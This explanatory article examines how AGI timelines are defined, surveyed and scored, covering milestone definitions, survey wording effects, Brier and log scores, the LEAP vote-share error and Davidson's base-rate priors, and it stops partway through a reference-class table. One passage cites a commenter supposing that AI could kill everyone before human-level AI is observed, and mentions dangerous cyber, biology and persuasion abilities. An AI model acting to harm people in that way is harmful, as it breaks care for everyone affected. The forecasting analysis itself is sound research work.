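# Calibrating AGI Timelines and Forecasts of What AGI Will Do to Humanity

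## What an AGI timeline forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at most or all economically useful mental work. An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of general ability. Forecasters base timelines on surveys of researchers, trends in computing power and AI abilities, mathematical models of AI research, and often plain judgement.

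The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology, and almost nobody noticed. A few years later, Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, suggested it to a group of researchers who needed a book title, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. The term long stayed in technical papers, and its meaning has shifted since it spread beyond them, as Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither man named a test for AGI, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

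Both were talking about OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. It scored 97.6% on a very hard mathematics test and 41.4% on a test of office workflows (吴, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, 2026). By November, METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration (Lifland, Halstead et al., *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

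### One distribution, several dates

In December 2025, forecaster Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, published a fairly typical timeline for the full automation of coding. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he put a 10% chance on arrival by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The median, the date with half the probability on either side, is mid-2032. The 10% date is five years earlier, and the 90% date is more than fifty years later. Timelines often stretch further after the median than before it, because AGI cannot arrive before today but could take many decades if some necessary method is missing.

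In a distribution of that shape, the mode, which is the most likely year, usually falls before the median. It also has a low probability by itself. Lifland's figures give a 40% chance that AGI arrives in the five years between mid-2027 and mid-2032, an average of eight percentage points a year, so even the most likely year is probably wrong. Someone who has to be ready for an early arrival should care more about the "10% by" date than about the mode or the median.

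A headline median can also hide the chance that the event doesn't happen at all. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a group of experts and skilled forecasters who answer regular questions about AI. In spring 2026 its median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, supposing that it does arrive by then, named 2050 as the middle year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Multiplying the two gives a chance of only about 40% by 2050. Even odds come somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (The sum is rough, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

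The best-known case of readers missing these distinctions is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. Many readers took the title for a confident prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, had a median of 2027 when drafting began in January 2024, but by publication his median had moved to 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change". In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

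Writing the story period by period may also have made the date earlier. A step can overrun by more than it can finish early, so its most likely length is shorter than its median length. A story that gives each step its most likely length therefore tends to finish earlier than the whole sequence typically would.

In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note at the top explaining that 2027 had been its authors' mode and that their medians were somewhat later. Later press coverage still contained errors, which the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* describes. The Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with the new model's output with every parameter set to its median, which can differ a good deal from the median of the simulated dates. They also treated that output as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's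 parameters. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

### The tests behind the dates

Each AGI date is a forecast of when AI will pass a particular test, and the tests differ more than the shared label "AGI" suggests. Eight tests recur. Two come from Metaculus, a website where the public posts and updates forecasts. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the parts of the weaker one, and the Longterm Wiki summarises the stronger. The AI Futures Project wrote three, and LEAP wrote one. The last two, HLMI (high-level machine intelligence) and FAOL (full automation of labour), come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The table lists the tests roughly from easiest to hardest.

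| Milestone | What has to happen | Limit on cost or computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak | One system passes a Turing test, scores 90% on Winograd questions (which need everyday knowledge), reaches the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, and explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* on under 100 hours' worth of play | None |
| Metaculus, strong | One system passes a Turing test, a robotics test, a broad knowledge exam (MMLU) and a programming test (APPS) | None |
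| Automated Coder (AC) | AI alone gets through an AGI project's coding as fast as its human coders would without AI | 5% of the project's computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI meets the AC test and also chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of top researchers | 1% of the project's computing power, besides the coding share |
| LEAP's AGI | A commercially available system beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times the cost of human labour |
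| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US | Any tenth of those jobs on half the country's AI computing power |
| FAOL | For every occupation, machines could do the work better than people | Cheaper than people |
| HLMI | "Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Cheaper than people |

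The ranking is only approximate, because few of these tests include one another. SAR includes AC by definition, and HLMI nearly includes FAOL, but otherwise AI can often pass one test and fail the next. The Longterm Wiki cautions that a system could pass every part of Metaculus's strong test and still be unable to work independently enough to replace an employee. An Automated Coder could replace a company's programmers and still fail Metaculus's strong test because it lacks robotics skills.

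LEAP's AGI and TED-AI are similar, but a system can meet either definition without meeting the other. If AI beats strong professionals at 92% of the tasks in every desk job, at a modest price, but people still have to do the remaining 8%, it meets LEAP's standard. It is not TED-AI, because it fully automates no job. An AI that fully automates 95% of remote jobs but is very bad at one of the remaining occupations would pass TED-AI's 95% test. It would fail LEAP's standard, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. LEAP's panellists also predict the year when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be later than the year it is built.

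The AI Futures Project describes two of its milestones in terms of a choice a company would make. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AC has arrived when the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. SAR has arrived, roughly, when a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR would likely come in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. The project also defines a milestone beyond TED-AI, artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional.

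These forecasts depend on conditions that headlines rarely mention. Respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible; before that, its forecasters had not decided whether to allow for deliberate slowdowns. A government-ordered pause that delayed TED-AI by five years would therefore not make the newer forecast wrong.

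### Capability, deployment and transformation

Forecasters who agree on a precise test for AGI may still be predicting different moments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, divides the arrival of AGI into stages. A capability exists as soon as some system has it, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment follows when people build that capability into widely used products and workflows. Societal transformation starts when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, since they are predicting different stages.

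The length of the gaps is hard to predict. American manufacturers adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, which shows that deployment can be quick, but the number of users is little evidence of productivity.

HLMI, FAOL and the AI Futures Project's milestones all concern capability. Metaculus's questions also require a public announcement, and LEAP's definition of AGI requires the system to be on the market. Some older forecasts instead predict the arrival of "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky defined in 2016 as AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

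### How far the wording moves the date

Grace and colleagues' survey contains the starkest example. In aggregate, researchers who answered the HLMI question gave a 50% chance by 2047, while those who answered the FAOL question gave a 50% chance by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance, 2027 and 2037, were only ten years apart.

This is odd, because HLMI should be at least as hard to achieve as the other. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation. A gap of more than sixty years also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample.

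Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have read FAOL as a question about adoption, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment. Their list of definitions also gives HLMI a much lower bar, the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller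 and Nick Bostrom.

Even when the definition is fixed, forecasts vary with how the question is asked. Respondents who named a year for each of several probabilities put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, while those who named a probability for each of several years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues gave the two versions equal weight in their average because they had no evidence that either was more accurate.

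The effect is smaller on Metaculus, and it makes more sense there because the tests actually differ in difficulty. In late October 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for the weak version and November 2030 for the strong one. By early December, the strong version's median on the page for *When will the first general AI system be devised* had moved to April 2030.

Better wording would not make everyone agree. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with the same training, employer and data still differ widely over dates.

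### Uneven abilities and the missing threshold

AI approaches human ability unevenly, and one objection to forecasting AGI is that this leaves no single threshold to predict. Sarma and colleagues allow that AI may remain exceptional in some fields and poor in others, without ever becoming generally competent. GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and office scores fit that description, and so do other results. The AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments that a system has to work out for itself, the model scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. 虎嗅网 reports that it can work independently for 12 hours if half of its attempts must succeed, but for only 70 minutes if four in five must. The same model can therefore be past a threshold for AGI or well short of it, depending on the benchmark, the set-up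 and the reliability required. 吴 cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who expects AGI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will find a turning point even afterwards.

A test that requires all tasks avoids most of this problem. For each task there is some date on which AI first does it better and more cheaply than people, and HLMI arrives on the latest of those dates. Uneven progress spreads the dates out and delays the last one, but doesn't make it less definite. LEAP's 90% rule is similar, since its date is when the last occupation reaches 90% of its tasks. The forecaster still has to decide beforehand how reliable the system must be and what equipment it may use, both of which the definition of HLMI leaves rather loose.

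*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) offers evidence on how far the last tasks will trail the others. It draws on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based work tasks, and finds broad, gradual improvement with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The paper projects 88–97% success on most text-based tasks by 2030 if the trend holds. These results weigh somewhat against a future in which AI stays brilliant at a few things and useless at the rest. But the sample includes only tasks that a language model could attempt, and success required only minimally sufficient quality, far below the standard of LEAP's 90th-percentile professional.

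A forecast based on an all-tasks test may date the wrong event, even if the test is well defined. A single task that AI can't do can delay HLMI for years after AI has changed nearly everything else. A commenter responding to the AI Impacts post on the 2023 survey argued that AI could kill everyone before anybody observed HLMI or FAOL, so that forecasts of either are little help in judging how close that danger is. Sarma and colleagues expect that dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion may come before AGI under any definition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written their safety frameworks on that basis, with stricter protections that take effect when a model shows a specific dangerous ability.

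## How calibration is measured when the event has not happened

A single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. If a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance and it arrives in 2029, the forecast may have been poor, or it may have been sensible and the less likely outcome occurred. To judge forecasters, people collect many forecasts and compare the stated probabilities with what happened.

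A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability happen, and likewise for other probabilities. This can be easy to achieve. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. But these forecasts don't help anyone plan around the rain, because they have no resolution, which is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

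### Scoring rules

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, measures calibration and resolution together. For $N$ questions, let $p_i$ be the stated probability of an event, and let $o_i$ be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average squared error:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Someone who is always certain and right scores 0, and someone who is always certain and wrong scores 1. To separate calibration from resolution, group the forecasts by stated probability. If $n_k$ forecasts gave the probability $p_k$, a share $\bar o_k$ of those events happened, and a share $\bar o$ of all the events happened, then

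$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar o_k)^2-\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2+\bar o(1-\bar o)$$

The three terms are miscalibration, resolution (which lowers the score) and uncertainty (which depends only on the events). The table applies this to ten AI milestones, six of which happen. Its last column gives the logarithmic score, another common scoring rule.

| Forecast | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log score |
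|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every milestone | 0.25 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 1.42 |
| 50% for every milestone | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 60% for every milestone | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 80% for five milestones, of which four happen; 40% for the other five, of which two happen | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 40% for the six that happen, 10% for the four that don't | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.59 |

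Saying 60% every time is perfectly calibrated when 60% of the milestones happen, but it scores barely better than saying 50%. The forecaster in the bottom row gave much too low a probability to every milestone that happened, but still scores better than the one who always said 60% because they ranked the milestones correctly. Someone who has consistently underestimated the pace of AI progress may still know which abilities will come first.

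Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. If a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ but reports $p$, the expected score is $q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$, which is lowest when $p=q$. A forecaster who believes 60% but says 80% to sound bold raises their expected score by 0.04. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the paper that introduced LEAP, that this incentive can fail if only the top few forecasters win large prizes. An extreme forecast has a worse expected score but may have a better chance of coming first.

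The logarithmic score is proper too. It averages the negative logarithm of whatever probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\big(\text{probability given to what happened}\big)$$

The log score differs from the Brier score mainly for forecasts near 0% or 100%. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. The Brier penalty for a 5% forecast is 0.90, and for a 0.1% forecast it would have been 0.998, hardly more. The log penalties are 3.0 and 6.9, and the penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite. This difference matters in arguments about AGI, where one person can give a 1% chance to an outcome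 that another gives 0.01%.

A timeline gives a probability for every date, so scoring it takes one more step. Let $F(t)$ be the stated probability that AGI arrives by date $t$, and $T$ the date when it does arrive. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

$$\text{CRPS}=\int\big(F(t)-\mathbf{1}\{t\ge T\}\big)^2\,dt$$

where the second term is 0 before AGI arrives and 1 afterwards. In effect, the CRPS asks "will it have arrived by then?" about every date and adds up the Brier scores. The result is in years. Suppose one forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive at the start of 2032, and another spreads the probability evenly from the start of 2028 to the start of 2036. Both have a median of 2032. If AGI arrives at the start of 2030, the certain forecaster scores 2 years and the cautious one 1.17. If it arrives exactly at the start of 2032, they score 0 and 0.67.

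LEAP usually asks for three points on the curve, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and uses a proper rule for each. For a 25th percentile, every year by which the forecast is too late costs 0.75, and every year by which it is too early costs 0.25. In spring 2026 the panel's median 25th percentile for AGI, supposing it arrives before 2100, was 2039, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. By this rule, an expert who gave that answer would lose 6.75 points if AGI arrived in 2030, but only 2.25 if it arrived in 2048. (Averaging this loss over all percentiles and doubling it gives the CRPS.)

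Calibration can be lost when a panel averages its members' forecasts. Suppose two forecasters predict a series of events, half of which happen. For each event, one forecaster knows the answer and says 0% or 100%, while the other has no idea and says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated. Their average is always 25% or 75%, but the events given 75% happen every time. Murphy and colleagues mention this problem when they pool their experts' distributions. Because of it, the width of a pooled distribution may not match what the evidence supports.

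### Ten milestones, one trend

The ten milestones in the table amount to fewer than ten separate tests because their outcomes are related. The same larger computers and better training methods help with mathematics, coding and office work, so when one advances quickly in a given year, the others usually do too.

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for ten AI milestones. Progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each milestone has a 90% chance of happening if it is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. The right forecast for each milestone is then 60%. But about nine of the ten will happen if progress is fast and about three if it is slow, so a forecaster who understood the situation perfectly will look miscalibrated either way.

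An overconfident forecaster may look better than a calibrated one. Someone who was sure of fast progress and gave every milestone 90% would have an expected Brier score of 0.09 if progress was fast, against 0.18 for a forecaster who said 60%. If progress was slow, the scores would be 0.57 and 0.30. After a fast decade, the overconfident forecaster will seem to have won on ten questions, but will have made only one correct 50/50 guess, about the pace of progress.

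Ordinary statistical tests go wrong for the same reason. If ten milestones had independent 60% chances, nine or more of them would happen only about 5% of the time, and an observer might fairly conclude that 60% had been too low. With the common trend, nine or more happen 37% of the time. For judging average calibration, the number of independent tests that $n$ milestones are worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

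where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them. In this example $\rho$ is 0.375, so the ten milestones are worth about 2.3. Adding more hardly helps, since the number can never exceed $1/\rho$, or about 2.7, even with a thousand benchmarks.

Real forecasting errors seem to cluster by subject. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together experts and superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology. Because errors on the same subject ran in the same direction, the results suggest that the 38 questions amount to far fewer than 38 independent tests. Asking about things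 that can move separately probably helps. LEAP includes questions on investment and electricity as well as on AI's abilities, adoption and effects on society, and AI could easily improve fast while hospitals adopt it slowly.

### Why AGI has tested nobody yet

Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecast of AGI's arrival has yet had an outcome to check it against, so nobody has a track record on the question. Because AGI can arrive only once, each forecaster will have just one score even after it does, and as the ten milestones showed, one lucky guess can beat a better forecast.

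Missed deadlines are a partial exception, because anyone who was certain of AGI by 2020 was wrong. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Most of the predictions were informal and had vague targets. Modern timelines that give probabilities are harder to prove wrong. If one forecaster gave AGI a 2% chance of arriving in a particular year and another gave it 10%, the absence of AGI that year favours the 2% forecaster by a ratio of only 98 to 90. Researchers who want to compare forecasters sooner have to score them on something else.

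### Nearer milestones

Researchers can instead score forecasts of outcomes that will be known sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes this approach in the XPT, where participants made forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050. The institute plans to check whether those who did well on the early dates also do well on the later ones.

Correlated outcomes weaken this kind of evidence, and so does the order in which answers arrive. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis resolved that question as "yes" fourteen years early. Nobody could have recorded a "no" until 2040. Before a deadline passes, the questions that already have answers are therefore disproportionately those where progress was fast, and cautious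 forecasters look worse on them than they will once all the questions have answers. Scorers can avoid this bias by waiting for each deadline, or by asking about many short, fixed periods.

Connecting a milestone to AGI is harder. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, than people who expected it later. But someone can also have a long timeline because they think benchmarks are weak evidence of how close HLMI is. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and the company Mechanize. Two forecasters could predict every benchmark equally well until 2030 and still give AGI dates decades apart, and their forecasting scores would not show whose date was more likely to be right.

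In the XPT, the participants who were most and least worried about AI disagreed widely about whether it would cause human extinction but largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups expect the same things by 2030, seeing those things happen won't show which group is right about 2100.

In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute therefore had 22 people look together for questions on which the worried and sceptical camps did differ. The worried participants gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. They looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most. This is a better use of short-range questions than scoring people on whatever benchmark is available, but it works only if the two camps expect to observe different things by 2030.

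### Forecasts of other people's forecasts

Another approach is to score people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers, which can be done almost at once, even for a question about 2100. The XPT paid bonuses for accurate predictions of this kind, and the Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether such accuracy is an early sign of reliability on long-range questions.

One version is reciprocal scoring, in which organisers split forecasters into two groups that can't confer, and each person predicts the other group's median forecast. Someone who thinks the other group is careful and well informed will expect it to find the same evidence and reach roughly the same conclusion, so their best prediction of its median will be close to their own honest estimate. LEAP may use this or a similar method in future, although none of the questions in its first three rounds did.

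The reasoning fails when everyone shares a mistake, because the method can only show who understands the prevailing opinion. If both groups underestimate AI, the people who underestimate it by the usual amount will get the best scores. Someone who has noticed a real reason to expect AGI soon, and knows the others have missed it, would score better by leaving it out of their forecast.

This makes one XPT result hard to interpret. Participants who were best at predicting the others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. That would be evidence for low risk if people who predict their peers well also predict the distant future well, but nobody has yet shown that they do. Perhaps people close to the group's typical view find that view easier to guess.

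### Settling a question by vote

LEAP settles as many questions as it can with outside data. When there is no such data, its panel decides the answer by majority vote, as it will for AGI.

Someone has to decide whether AGI has arrived, or anyone can declare that it has, as Jensen Huang did. Murphy and colleagues also cite earlier research in which similar combined expert estimates proved accurate in hindsight. But if experts vote on the outcome, forecasters have to predict the voters as well as the technology, and the voters can change. The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first round and the second. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Reweighting the answers to correct for this made no meaningful difference to the 2025 results, but a shift in membership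 could decide a close vote in 2040.

Voters also need to use the same definition. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 report compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote compares it with "the top human performance", which AI could reach years later.

The best-known problem with a LEAP vote concerns a different question, from the first round. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match for the real world at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most domains. The average prediction was that 23% of panellists would choose this scenario. When Murphy and colleagues published the results in November 2025, they reported this predicted vote share as the average expert's belief that there was a "23% chance" of the world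 most closely resembling the rapid scenario.

But a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal, who credits Yarrow Bouchard with spotting the mistake, distinguishes three questions that the paper had run together:

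- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

LEAP asked only the last of these questions. A footnote described the results as answers to the middle one, and the main text treated them as answers to the first.

The answers can differ a lot. Take an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and who expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. That expert should give a 36% chance that the panel chooses "rapid". For vote shares, titotal imagines a panel of 57, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 would choose it otherwise. An expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely should then expect about 21 votes, or 37% of the panel. (The post has 20 votes and 35%.) LEAP scores these answers by squared error,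 so 37% is the expert's best answer. On the same assumptions, an expert who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had almost no chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the paper, which now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute also defended the question, arguing that nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress" unless someone rules on whether it happened, and that it trusts the panel's collective judgement more than any one member's. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, gave the example of Bob, a stubborn expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens, but whose prediction of his colleagues' answers is still useful. Karger added that the paper's five main findings rest on many other results.

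That last point is fair, but correcting the sentence doesn't show what respondents meant. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some of the answers behind the 23% are probably vote shares and others probabilities, and nobody can now tell which are which. titotal suggests first asking for each expert's own probability, then adding a question about the panel, which LEAP can score.

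*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) raises a separate objection that the correction doesn't address. Even the slow scenario describes considerable progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. An expert who expects AI to stall has no option that fits, and the ambitious starting point may have biased everyone's answers towards faster progress.

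### Does forecasting skill carry over?

The case for giving superforecasters extra weight on AGI depends on whether skill at precise, short-term questions carries over to vague, long-term ones. This is plausible because many habits of good forecasters have little to do with the subject. They look up how often similar things have happened, break a question into parts and change their minds in small steps. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that superforecasters kept up their performance over several years of geopolitical questions. On the 38 XPT questions, which covered subjects including AI and climate technology, superforecasters and experts both did substantially better than educated members of the public. So the skill seems to carry over to other subjects, at least over about three years.

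Results on the same 38 questions are also a reason not to give superforecasters special weight on AGI. Overall they did no better than the experts, and both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. Alexander calls AI progress an anomaly because forecasting methods that work elsewhere seem to fail there, with top forecasters underestimating its speed every year. Some of the specialists he spoke to don't think there is anything to explain, and several years of errors in the same direction may be one mistake about one trend. Superforecasters' records also come mostly from questions resolved within two years. They learned from quick feedback, which is almost entirely missing for someone forecasting AGI for 2050.

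Forecasters can do worse when only the form of a question changes. Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested the AI forecasters of about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another, they did significantly worse. Those systems were older, and human skill may hold up better. Still, a question about AGI in 2050 seems to differ from an ordinary question much more than a conditional question about next year does.

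Even if skill did carry over, skilled forecasters might not favour any particular timeline. Murphy and colleagues compared the forecasts that members of the public made for LEAP with their accuracy in earlier studies. The correlations were weak, between −0.2 and 0.27. More accurate people expected somewhat slower progress on self-driving cars and drug discovery, but more investment in AI. There was no sign in these results that better forecasters expect AGI especially early or late.

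Because history happens only once, the institute is also testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can replay the same position many times and see how often each outcome occurs, or go back to a saved game, change one thing and measure the effect. This lets them check a probability against an observed frequency, which is impossible for AGI. Forecasting a game is presumably easier than forecasting the world, but the hope is that the gaps in performance between kinds of question, such as ordinary and causal ones, are similar in both.

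Sarma and colleagues currently see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the field, and superforecasters, who know forecasting. Short-range records are probably more useful for ruling out bad forecasters than for choosing among good ones, because someone who is badly calibrated about next year has given no reason to trust their view of 2050. The XPT's 2030 and 2050 questions will test forecasts made eight and 28 years ahead, but the 2050 answers will come in the year that LEAP's median expert gives for AGI.

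## Base rates, breakthroughs and the effect of optimism

Forecasters can estimate the probability of AGI without knowing how AI works. Some researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since the field began at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956, and after 70 years no system passes the stricter tests for it. Forecasters who take the outside view predict the next ten years from that record and from how long other ambitious projects took. Those who take the inside view start from the methods researchers use and what those methods still can't do.

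### Seventy failed years

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then take the share of successes. For AGI, counting 70 years without it as 70 failures and adding the two imaginary results gives one success in 72, so the chance of AGI is 1.4% next year and about 12% over the next ten years.

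Tom Davidson showed in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, that Laplace's rule of succession gives new projects far too high a chance of success. Applied at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within one year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. If an attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year chance rises from 91% to 99%.

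Davidson kept Laplace's way of learning from failure but replaced the 50% starting point with a number $p$, the first-trial probability. This is the chance of success on the first attempt, judged before anyone has tried. In the simplest version, after $n$ failed trials,

$$P(\text{success on the next trial})=\frac{1}{n+1/p}$$

Setting $p=1/2$ gives Laplace's rule again. The result is a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next period given that it hasn't happened yet. Davidson's central choice was $p=1/300$ a year. With 70 failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/370, or about 0.27%. Over ten years most of the terms cancel:

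$$1-\frac{369}{370}\times\frac{370}{371}\times\dots\times\frac{378}{379}=1-\frac{369}{379}\approx 2.6\%$$

The table applies the formula to other starting points.

| First-trial probability | Median wait, as seen from 1956 | Chance next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 0.83% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 0.59% | 5.6% |
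| 1/300 | 299 years | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 years | 0.09% | 0.9% |

The 70 failures lower a starting yearly chance of 1/300 by less than a fifth, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries shouldn't be surprised that it didn't arrive in the first few decades. Davidson concluded that a sceptic's very low probability has to come from a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, rather than mainly from the record of failure.

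Another setting, which Davidson called the number of virtual successes, $v$, determines how much failures lower the yearly chance; $n/v$ then takes the place of $n$ in the formula. If $p$ is 1/100, a hundred failures lower the yearly chance to 1/200 when $v=1$, to 1/1,100 when $v=0.1$ and only to 1/110 when $v=10$. Davidson thought the drop was too large at $v=0.1$ and too small at $v=10$, and mostly used $v=1$.

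That leaves $p$. Davidson chose it by looking at four reference classes, groups of cases that resemble AGI in some way.

| Reference class | What Davidson took it to suggest for $p$ |
|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on cautious assumptions and 1/50 on hopeful ones |
| Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or too many of them would be due within a decade |
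| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
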